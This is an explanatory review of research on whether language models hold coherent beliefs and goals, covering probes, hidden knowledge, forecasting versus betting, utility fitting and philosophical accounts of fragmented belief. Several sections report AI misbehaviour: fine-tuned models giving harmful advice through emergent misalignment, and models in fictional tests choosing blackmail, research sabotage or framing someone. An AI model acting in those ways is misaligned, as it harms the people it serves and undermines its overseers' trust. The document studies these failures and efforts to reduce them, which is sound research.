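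The outcome also depends on the instructions. When the prompt told Llama to treat the user as authoritative, it gave the context answer even when that answer was less dominant, and the memory answer more dominant, than in other cases where it gave the context answer. The instruction seems to have changed both how strong each answer was and how the model chose between them.

The measure may partly reflect the text the model is writing. Reasoning such as "the user says London, but I know it was Paris" would probably make both names decodable whatever the model believed, and reasoning that leads up to "Paris" is likely to mention Paris more. Leaving out the last token before the answer made almost no difference, but Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave a comparison with the written text to future work. Also, "Paris" by itself is not a belief, since a name is neither true nor false. In Herrmann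 and Levinstein's terms, the experiment gives some evidence of use but doesn't address the other three conditions.

### One slot for what Anna thinks and what is true

A model often has to keep two answers apart because each is right for a different question. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked for the fact. A model could do this by keeping Anna's beliefs in one store and reality in another.

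Steele and colleagues looked for a small set of directions in the residual stream that controls the colour in the answer. Copying only the model's state along these directions from a prompt about a different colour should change the answer to that colour. They searched using only one kind of question, about belief or about reality, and then tested the directions on the other kind. There, the copying had 95% of its usual effect in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B, compared with about 3% for random directions. They call the directions they found a value slot. The model can still give either colour, so it retains both, but it encodes them in the same way.

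A second set of directions, at the end of the question, selects between belief and reality, and Steele and colleagues call it a router. They found it by copying part of the state from a question about another object with a third colour. The answer switched from Anna's colour to the real one, or the reverse, in every case. It never became the third colour, so the copied directions had selected a value already in the original prompt. The directions that select Anna's belief are largely different from those that select reality, and using the wrong set had at most 28% of the effect of the right one.

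The value slot also joins two pathways, one for beliefs the text states and one for beliefs the model has to infer from what a character saw. Changing which event a character had seen changed the inferred belief in 99% of prompts on Qwen2.5-7B, but didn't change stated beliefs. Yet in the models without instruction training, directions found with either kind of prompt had 74–97% of their usual effect on the other kind, so two different computations can produce results in the same format.

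This is good evidence against separate stores for belief and reality in this task. It doesn't show that the model's own knowledge shares a format with claims in the prompt, because the prompt supplied both colours. A closer test would use a prompt stating that Anna believes the capital of Poland is London, and leave the model to recall Warsaw. Steele and colleagues studied models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They take no position on whether the states they found meet the conditions for belief.

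### Answers that a model doesn't give

Several studies have found the right answer inside models that give a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model may encode the correct answer and still consistently generate an incorrect one. *Inside-Out* (2025), by Gekhman and colleagues, made this idea of hidden knowledge more precise. For each question, they compared the model's scores for correct and incorrect answers. A model's knowledge of the fact is then

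$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

A question with two acceptable answers and 50 wrong ones gives 100 pairs of one acceptable and one wrong answer, and a model that ranks 97 of them correctly scores 0.97. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that Gekhman and colleagues found correct answers that a model ranked first but failed to generate even over many samples.

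A model may fail to give the right answer because it rarely produces the first token and so never gets to the rest. *On the Tip of the Tongue* tests for this by supplying only that token and letting the model continue. As a control, it also supplies the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that were equally probable beforehand. The paper also cites Calderon and colleagues (2026), who found that frontier models are limited more by failures of recall than by facts missing from their weights. Such failures don't require a rival pathway, because a single store that is hard to read could cause them, as it could the gap between producing and judging answers.

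A model may also withhold an answer it could give. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic method in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger response to it. Dingeto gave eight models questions with candidate answers and used their internal states to infer which answer they recognised as correct. The method was right 70–87% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and 28–40% of the time on questions the models couldn't answer.

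Dingeto's models had to recognise the right answer among the candidates. Recognition stayed high when a model withheld an answer it had learned. After unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge, recognition fell to the level seen on questions whose answers the model had not learned. An answer from memory can therefore survive inside a model that prints something else, though these results don't show that the model could produce that answer without seeing the candidates.

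Some knowledge that seems hidden may be visible in the model's output. Suppose a model's logit for "true" exceeds its logit for "false" by 4 on true sentences and by 2 on false ones. The model will call every sentence true, so it will be right half the time on a balanced test. A probe could separate the two groups perfectly, but so could a threshold of 3 on the difference between the logits. A probe reveals hidden knowledge only if it is more accurate than both the model's printed answers and a classifier based on its logits.

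*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compares a probe with the model's own margin between answers, using a puzzle about an ant that walks across a grid. The model sees the ant's moves and a proposed final position. Each wrong position is the right one for another path, so the position alone doesn't show whether it is correct. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the margin scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing anything down, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54. So the probe provided extra information when the model could partly solve the problem, but almost none when it couldn't.

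*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers its title question "Mostly Not". When models wrote their own answers, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. The paper argues that researchers must rule out such clues before they can establish hidden knowledge. The dispute is therefore still open, and the ant puzzle suggests that any extra knowledge in the hidden states may be modest.

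### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe may also find a pattern that plays no part in the model's answer. Sturgeon and colleagues, who studied models playing historical figures, acknowledge that their truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. They also trained a probe to distinguish claims that people of a period believed from claims those people would have called false. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for truth, so a model can represent a claim as accepted in that period without representing it as true.

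Steele and colleagues show how a probe can mislead. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the colour words perfectly distinguished colours in the clause about Anna from colours in the clause about reality. But the value slot that controls the answer treats colours from both clauses alike, and the model selects between them at the end of the question. Someone who had only the probe result might have concluded that the model separates belief from reality at the colour words. The model may still use the information the probe found, perhaps to locate the right colour, but the probe can't show whether it does.

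Interventions can help to show whether a model uses an inner state. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that state. Marks and Tegmark similarly altered candidate truth directions and checked whether the model still classified statements correctly. Schouten and colleagues found that the directions their probes identified play a causal role in a model's inferences from one sentence to another.

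Steering can still mislead, because a strong enough push may produce an effect that never occurs in a normal run. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that their search could find directions that control the answer without being part of the model's usual mechanism, so they removed the router's directions from normal runs without inserting anything. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 0% on questions about Anna's belief and from 100% to 2.2% on questions about reality, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

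That establishes use in one narrow task. A belief should affect many tasks, and Herrmann and Levinstein say that comprehensive tests don't yet exist because nobody knows how a model's overall computation draws on its beliefs. For instance, true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would behave quite differently. For a model with competing pathways, a useful experiment would alter one candidate state for "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and then check which capital the model names, whether it accepts the statement as true, and which city it relies on when planning a visit to the Polish parliament. If only the true-or-false judgement changed, the state would belong to one pathway rather than being a belief that the whole model uses.

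## Whether a model's goals and actions hold together

A model that contradicts itself about facts may still have a consistent goal. Suppose a travel assistant has to fly a user to the Polish parliament. In the invented example from earlier, the model gave "Warsaw" a probability of 27% under one wording and 73% under another. If reaching the parliament is worth 10 points and missing it is worth nothing, the expected value of a flight is

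$$EV(\text{city}) = 10 \times P(\text{the parliament is in that city})$$

Under the first wording, London scores 7.3 and Warsaw 2.7, so the assistant books London. Under the second, the scores are reversed and it books Warsaw, although its goal hasn't changed. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction between a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are, and a world model, which describes what is likely to happen.

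A model could also have accurate and stable beliefs but conflicting goals. For example, it could book the right flight for one user and deliberately book the wrong one for another. Researchers therefore can't establish that a model's goals conflict from conflicts over facts, and have to look at what it chooses. But every choice depends on both beliefs and goals, so a changed choice doesn't by itself show which of them changed.

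### Forecasts and bets

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, compared seven models' forecasts with their bets on 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They took each model's forecast both from its scores for "T" and "F" when it had to answer with one letter and from the probability it wrote after analysing the question. They then gave the model the market's probability, told it how to value its winnings, and asked it to bet.

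If the value of money is logarithmic, so that each extra dollar matters less, the best share of one's capital to stake on "Yes" is

$$f = \frac{p - m}{1 - m}$$

where $p$ is the bettor's own probability and $m$ is the market's. A model that puts the revenue question at 55.4% when the market has it at 45.4% should stake 18.3% of its capital. If its own figure is below the market's, it should bet on "No".

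No model bet on the side its forecast favoured more than 79% of the time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often did worse than chance, betting against their forecasts more than half the time. With logarithmic values, most models' bets were on average further from the best bet than a bet of zero.

The strongest models knew how to bet. GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models bet perfectly when the question was a fair coin toss at mispriced odds. Deference to the market price can't explain the reversals either. If a model moves its forecast from 60% halfway towards a market price of 45%, the new forecast is 52.5%. That is above the market price, so the model should still bet on "Yes".

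But the betting prompt told the model to form its own estimate first and let it reason, so the model may have reached a new forecast before it bet. Its bets were fairly stable, usually going in the same direction whether it was maximising money or its logarithm. A stable forecast in one format and a stable, contrary bet in another could come from two pathways that estimate the same probability differently. The model would then have two conflicting beliefs, and may be acting consistently on one of them. Pal and colleagues studied only outputs in this experiment, so it can't show whether this happened. Asking for the forecast and the bet in the same reply would help, and they suggest having models state a belief before they act on it.

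Whether a model's action seems to fit its belief can depend on how researchers measure the belief. In another test, Pal and colleagues challenged the models' answers and checked whether each model held on more often to the answers it was more confident in. They scored this from −1 to +1, with a negative score meaning that the model held on more often to answers it was less confident in. On short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when they inferred its confidence from logits, but +0.64 when they used the share of 100 sampled answers that agreed. Steering also raised some of the worst scores, for example from −0.47 to +0.46 for a Mistral model on hard science questions. This is evidence that an internal signal can affect when a model gives up an answer, but not that the model normally uses that signal to weigh its confidence.

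Forecasting accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model would bet on its forecasts. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between accuracy and consistent betting ranged from 0.11 to 0.64, depending on the set-up. With so few models, a correlation below about 0.79 could easily arise by chance, so these figures are compatible with no relationship or with quite a strong one. There is no reason to expect a close link, because consistency measures whether bets match forecasts, not whether the forecasts are accurate. For example, a poor forecaster who always says 50% and bets accordingly is still perfectly consistent.

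Performance did predict how well the models revised their beliefs. Pal and colleagues gave each model part of a patient's record and asked for the probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They compared the second answer with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates. The typical gap ranged from about 24 percentage points in Llama to 50 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and models that diagnosed better also agreed more closely with Bayes' rule (a correlation of 0.96). In every model except GPT-4o, the second answer was less accurate than the first despite the added information, which is a failure to use evidence and doesn't involve goals.

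### Consistently wrong or wrong in different ways

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach goals through errors. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should keep failing in the same way, whereas a model without a stable goal should fail differently each time. They ran models on the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

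Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct result, and variance is how much individual results differ from that average. Suppose a program has to pass ten tests, and two models each fail three of them on average. Model A fails the same three tests on every attempt. Model B fails each of the ten tests on 30% of its attempts. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the target for each test is 1.

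Model A averages 0 on each of the three tests it fails. Its squared bias is 3 × 1² = 3, and its variance is 0. Model B averages 0.7 on every test, so its squared bias is 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 and its variance is 10 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 2.1. Both have a total error of 3, but variance accounts for none of A's error and 70% of B's. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence. They used this calculation for coding tasks and a related one for multiple-choice questions.

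The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, coding and questions about AI safety. They also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

| Comparison | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|
| Tasks with longer reasoning or more actions | Higher in every setting |
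| Longer attempts at the same question | Higher, with similar accuracy |
| Larger Qwen3 models, easy questions | Lower |
| Larger Qwen3 models, hardest questions | Level or higher, but noisy |
| Larger models imitating the search program | Higher |
| A bigger allowance for reasoning | Slightly lower, except in Sonnet 4 |

The result for length is the most consistent. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty can't explain why long attempts at a question varied more than short attempts at the same question. Length may still be a symptom of the variation rather than a cause, since a model that is unsure how to continue will probably write more. The last row of the table supports this reading, because allowing more reasoning did not make the errors more varied.

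The effect of model size is less simple. In the search task, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably over many steps. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That conclusion is stronger than the measure supports. Model A's repeated failures might equally come from a wrong goal or from not knowing how leap years work. Variance doesn't rule out a goal either. Sonnet 4's replies to an open-ended question about being disconnected differed on nearly every run, but a person can argue for the same thing in many different ways.

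The share of variance can also rise because a model is improving. On a single pass-or-fail question, this share equals the model's success rate. In the Poland example, a model that answers "Warsaw" 27% of the time has an incoherence of 27%, and the rewording that raises its success rate to 73% also raises its incoherence to 73%. Larger models may therefore look less coherent on hard questions partly because they sometimes succeed where smaller ones always fail.

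Hägele and colleagues did not study what causes the variance inside the models. Two evenly matched pathways could cause it through random sampling, but a pathway that always overrides the other would produce bias, as in the small models that could compute 5 + 8 = 13 and still accepted 16. We therefore can't tell from either kind of error whether the pathways disagree. The tasks also had known right answers, and the researchers considered the training objectives reasonably well matched to the tasks. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models become more capable.

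### Choosing between two outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences become more coherent as models grow. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question with the outcomes in both orders, then combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

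They then looked for a single set of utilities that fits all the choices. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability that a model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$p_{xy} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ turns the fraction into a probability using the normal distribution. If the parrot's utility averages 1, the goldfish's averages 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

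These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers the parrot to the goldfish, the goldfish to a hamster and the hamster to the parrot. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1%. The preferences also carried over to some open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. On these questions, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

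The basic result also holds in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices overall, and at least 88.9% for each model on each subject. But the paper also reports that such preferences can fail to motivate behaviour.

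This contradicts Hägele and colleagues less directly than it might seem, because combining many answers removes much of the variance they set out to measure. In their tests, averaging several attempts by o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left bias unchanged. Choosing between "A" and "B" also takes one step, while the variance they measured grew most on long tasks. A model can have stable average preferences and still act erratically when carrying out a plan.

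Asking in both orders cancels out a bias towards the first option, but a model that always answers "A" would then appear exactly indifferent between any two outcomes. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much such details of format matter. They gave five leading models 180 survey questions on social and political attitudes, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of the words. These changes in format often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

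Khan and colleagues also re-examined one of Mazeika and colleagues' most striking results, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They found that the pattern of valuing lives by country did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. Without that option, a model with no real preference still has to answer "A" or "B", and if it breaks ties in a regular way, its answers will look like a ranking. If someone always picked the alphabetically first country, their choices would never form a cycle and a utility function would fit them perfectly, so coherence alone can't distinguish values from habits of answering.

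A model that ranks options consistently may still assign them inconsistent values. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had models judge what a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, swapping the second for the first should be worth $10 to them. The models' judgements were not consistent in this way and did not fit any single utility function. But these judgements were about a user's preferences, so the inconsistency may lie in how models estimate other people's values.

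The only internal evidence in this dispute comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's hidden states. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. As with the probes for truth, only an intervention could show whether the model uses this information when it chooses.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

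Fine-tuning, or further training, on harmful examples from one narrow subject can make a model behave badly on unrelated ones. This effect is called emergent misalignment. In the original case, models trained to write code with security holes later gave harmful advice and toxic replies to ordinary questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect appears across model families, sizes and training methods, even when the training makes only a very small change to the weights. Emergent misalignment is the clearest evidence against the idea that separate pathways control a model's behaviour in each area, because training in one area should then leave the others mostly unchanged.

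*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that safe behaviour in many areas depends on shared directions in a model's internal states. Training on insecure code could weaken or reverse those directions, which would worsen behaviour in all of those areas.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this idea with an intervention. It identifies a small set of directions in the model's internal states that existed before the harmful training. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned replies 27.7% of the time. When the experimenters removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate fell to 0%, and the replies became more coherent. Adding the same directions to the original model produced broad misalignment without any harmful training, and adding them more strongly produced more misalignment.

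The directions overlapped a lot with one linked to the model's usual role as an assistant, so the intervention might have worked by disturbing that role. But removing only the part that didn't overlap also reduced misalignment to 0%. As the paper acknowledges, a general improvement in alignment could look the same as the removal of a shared route. Adding the directions caused misalignment, however, which shows that they can change behaviour across subjects by themselves.

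Some of the same attention heads may also be involved in models fine-tuned on different harmful subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares such models and traces how much each head contributes to a direction associated with misaligned replies. Three heads appeared in the same positions across the models. When the experimenters swapped those heads' outputs between models while keeping the text fixed, the outputs could partly replace one another. Because the replacement was only partial, each model probably also has some mechanisms of its own.

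Misalignment also spreads unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning could predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. The shifts that fine-tuning caused in the model's internal states on training and test prompts had moderate to high overlap, and were more alike when the prompts' original states were more alike. These findings fit a shared influence that affects some questions much more than others.

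These experiments are good evidence that a single direction can make harmful replies more likely on many subjects, but those replies need not serve a common goal. Even before the intervention, nearly three-quarters of the fine-tuned model's replies were not misaligned, which would be odd if the model were steadily pursuing a harmful aim. The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites findings that the measured rate changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same replies, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

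### How far good behaviour spreads

Shared control should let good behaviour spread as well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic, mostly on the older models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their main test put a model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve its goal. Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average.

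Training on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example replies also explained the ethical reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of text brought it to about 1%. But training on situations like the test did little to improve the model in broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations very different from the test.

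Kutasov and colleagues got better results from a less obvious kind of training. They wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The assistant faces no dilemma itself and takes no action. Training on these conversations reduced misconduct in the test about as much as the best training on test-like situations, using about 1/28 as much text, and gave the best overall result in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered greatly. The misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1% when the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude revised each reply to fit the principles Anthropic had written for it.

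They also trained models on documents about those principles and on stories of AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large set of these reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefits of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

Some of the results still point to divisions within the model. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the documents answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and the gap remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. The training may change a character the model can play more than it changes the model in general. All these results concern behaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods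 work.

Other training has also carried over well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents developed each method for a well-defined problem, so these results don't show that fixing deception would also fix an unrelated fault.

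Anthropic's overall experience has been less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' findings, because they were looking for methods that generalise widely and tried many that did not, including training on test-like situations. Training can therefore transfer broadly, but developers can't assume it has just because a model does well in the situations it was trained for.

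What a model has already learned may affect how far such training generalises and in which direction. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about different sets of principles before training them on the same examples of good behaviour. The models then applied different values in new situations. The same good behaviour in training can therefore be consistent with more than one set of values, and developers may not find out which set a model has learned until it faces a situation where those values favour different actions.

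## Arguments for and against treating a model as one agent

Two people could accept every experimental result about competing pathways and still disagree about whether "What does this model think?" has an answer. An agent acts on its beliefs and goals, and philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief.

### What does a book think?

The Decoder quotes Josh Batson's example of a book that calls pizza the best food on page 5 and pasta the best food on page 17. It would be silly to ask which the book really prefers. To apply to models, the example needs the premises that there is no further fact about what a book thinks when its pages disagree, and that a model's answers also come from separate parts that nothing coordinates. If both hold, there is no further fact about what a model thinks when its answers disagree. Batson says this can happen within one conversation, where Claude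 may wander off, "and now you're not talking to Claude but something else".

The premise that a model's pathways are as separate as the pages of a book is too strong. Page 17 would read the same if someone tore out page 5, but changing one pathway in a model can change another's effect. A model computes each answer when asked, and its pathways interact during that computation. Their contributions add up in the same logits, and some attention heads serve both recall and copying. In the banana experiment, the heads behind "Yes" and the heads behind "No" received many of the same features.

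Still, a model doesn't have a belief just because its routes share an output. A vote-counting machine combines thousands of opinions into one result but has no opinion of its own.

The premise about books is also doubtful. The philosopher David Lewis (1982), in *Logic for Equivocators*, speaks of what is true "according to" a body of information, such as an encyclopedia, a novel or a person's beliefs. Even an inconsistent encyclopedia contains some claims and not others, so it makes sense to ask what is true according to it. But an encyclopedia never acts on what it contains. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) similarly points out that someone can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, even though the snow doesn't know anything about animals.

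Batson's comparison is a good reason not to assume that a model's answers all come from one hidden opinion. It doesn't show that models have no beliefs, because people also contradict themselves and still have beliefs.

### Lewis's street and railway

Lewis once believed three things about Princeton: Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis's explanation is that he held the beliefs in two overlapping fragments, which he used in different situations. One fragment included the street's direction, the other included the railway's, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. He never used all three beliefs at once, and after noticing the conflict he concluded that the street and the railway both ran northeast–southwest.

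On Lewis's account, a claim is true according to a person's beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment. Each of the three claims meets this test, but their combination does not, because no fragment contains all of them. Lewis also allows a stricter rule, under which a claim must be true according to every fragment. Only the claim that the street and railway are parallel would meet that rule. If one fragment of a model has Warsaw as the capital of Poland and another has London, the model believes both claims under the looser rule and neither under the stricter one. Under both rules, it can believe that Poland has a capital.

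If people can have inconsistent beliefs, inconsistency alone can't show that a model has no beliefs. This removes an objection but doesn't show that the model has beliefs. Consistency wouldn't show that either, since tracks in the snow are consistent and have no beliefs.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a fragmented mind in more detail by using an access table, which lists the situations a person might face and the information available to them in each. In their example, Jack can say which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in but can't name the person who lives in apartment 23-H. He has one piece of information and can use it for only one of these purposes.

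The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on a false law of gravity fits this format well:

| Situation | Information the model uses |
|---|---|
| Solving a physics problem | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Looking for errors in a text | The inverse cube law is false |

A model with the opposite pattern would solve problems correctly but accept the false law when it checks a text. "It believes both laws" would describe the two models equally well, although they behave differently. Elga and Rayo make this point with two witnesses to a crime. One picks bearded men from a line-up but helps a police artist draw a beardless man, and the other does the reverse. A description distinguishes the witnesses only if it includes these situations.

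An access table doesn't specify internal mechanisms, so its rows needn't correspond to separate parts of a brain or a network. The finding that one attention head can serve both memory and context therefore doesn't count against fragmented belief, and finding two separate circuits wouldn't establish it.

### Is fragmentation an explanation?

Aaron Norby, in *Against fragmentation* (2014), objects that positing fragments only redescribes the inconsistency. According to the theory, a belief guides behaviour when its fragment is active. But if "active" just means that the fragment is guiding behaviour, this explanation is circular. Psychologists could avoid the circularity by discovering which cues bring back which memories. Norby argues that they could then predict behaviour from the cues and would no longer need the fragments.

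The objection also applies to models. Rewording the question was enough to switch Qwen3-14B from the answer in its context to the answer from its memory. The wording predicts the answer, so it's unclear what saying the model has a "Warsaw fragment" adds.

The idea of a fragment would help explain the model's answers if the same wording also settled other answers. Lewis is inclined to think that ordinary logic holds within each fragment, though he says this would take some defending. If so, a wording that makes the model name London as Poland's capital should also make it place the Polish parliament in London and choose a flight there. One fragment would then predict many answers. If the wording changed only the name of the capital, the fragment would explain nothing.

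Norby also argues that the theory can't separate belief from mere acceptance. A friend might say, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat," and a listener who knows the tooth isn't gold may talk as if it were. The listener acts on the claim in one situation without believing it, and a fragmented belief would look the same. The Poland prompt raises the same difficulty, because a model might answer "London" only to go along with the premise.

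Elga and Rayo partly avoid this problem. They reject the idea that access to a claim in one situation is enough to believe it. They would say that someone believes a claim if the access table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with the belief. A model that answered "London" to one question and relied on Warsaw everywhere else would not believe that London is the capital.

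They don't say how much is enough, but they do limit how far one can divide a mind. The situations in the table have to be narrow enough to predict behaviour and broad enough to describe it systematically. Suppose a researcher asks about Poland's capital in 1,000 different ways. If two broad situations, such as "the prompt ends in a question" and "the prompt ends in an unfinished sentence", predict 950 of the answers, the model has a simple fragmented structure. If the researcher needs 600 situations, the table does little more than list the answers, and calling its rows beliefs explains almost nothing. Fragmentation on that scale would be a good reason to stop speaking of beliefs about Poland's capital. The researcher can also check whether a table made for Poland works for France.

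Other questions remain open even for people. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) represent one state of mind with several probability functions, each for a different choice, and require some coherence between them. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, lists how to evaluate the rationality of fragmented believers among the approach's unsolved problems. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks such models are a promising explanation of why people fail to put together what they know, but he still calls them "a crude simplification".

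### Belief as a predictable pattern

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we often predict a system best by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, an approach he called the intentional stance. The number of mechanisms inside the system doesn't matter. For example, Claude adds 36 and 59 through two pathways, but anyone who assumes it knows how to add will correctly predict that it will answer 95.

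*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that taking this stance implies nothing about what the system really is. Interpretationism, a stronger view, does make such a claim. Smolin and Wilder quote Goldstein and Lederman's version, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". Whether a system has those beliefs and desires then depends on how good the predictions have to be.

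One reasonable requirement for treating a model as an agent with beliefs is that doing so predicts its answers better than a simpler rule does. The smallest Pythia model nearly always favoured the city named in the prompt, even when the prompt denied that it was the capital. The rule "it repeats the city" predicts this almost perfectly, and adding beliefs would only make the predictions worse. The rule fails for the largest Pythia model, where a denial usually put the true capital ahead, so an account of what that model takes to be true could help explain its answers.

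Predictions should also hold in new situations. Smolin and Wilder tested this with three kinds of instruction that should lead to the same choice. A model might be told to act if an event's probability is above one third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to decide whether to take a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. Someone who puts the probability at 40% should act under all three. They fitted their predictions to two kinds of instruction and tested them on the third. They also fitted them to two subjects, such as kidney disease and the werewolf game, and tested them on another.

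The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models, explaining roughly 60–80% of the variation in their choices. For weaker models, they were much less accurate than when the researchers had already seen choices of the same kind. Weaker models also often required a higher probability to bet than to follow an equivalent rule, a difference that largely disappeared in the strongest models. By this standard, strong models behave much more like single believers than weaker ones do, at least when no stored fact contradicts the prompt.

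The pattern also varies by subject. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well each belief held up across a model's wider set of beliefs, in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For the typical model, average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. When a model gave two claims similar probabilities, the less stable one moved more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. A model could therefore meet the standard for having beliefs about geography and fall short for medicine, so it may be a mistake to ask whether it has beliefs in general.

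Treating a model as one agent is least reliable when its pathways conflict. A description that works on thousands of ordinary prompts can fail on an unusual one where a different pathway determines the answer. This approach can't predict when that will happen, so anyone who needs to know in advance has to study the model's mechanisms.

### Does a model have to be consistent?

A contradiction is a failing only in something that ought to be consistent. The norms of reasoning don't apply to a toaster, for example, so it can't be irrational. Hofweber and colleagues call such things arational and ask whether language models are among them.

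One argument is that the internal states of a model trained only on text aren't beliefs, because beliefs are meant to be true. A false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas nothing is wrong with imagining that one is head chef at a French restaurant. Training on text alone shapes a model's states to predict text, so a false picture of the world would serve that purpose if it predicted the text better. These states also don't need to be consistent, because the training text contradicts itself, while people learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

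Later training can change this. If developers reward truthful answers, truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, and those states can then be beliefs that ought to agree. Training on text chosen for its truth or connecting the model to a camera might have the same effect. On this view, a modern assistant may be irrational when it contradicts itself about Poland, even though GPT-2 is not.

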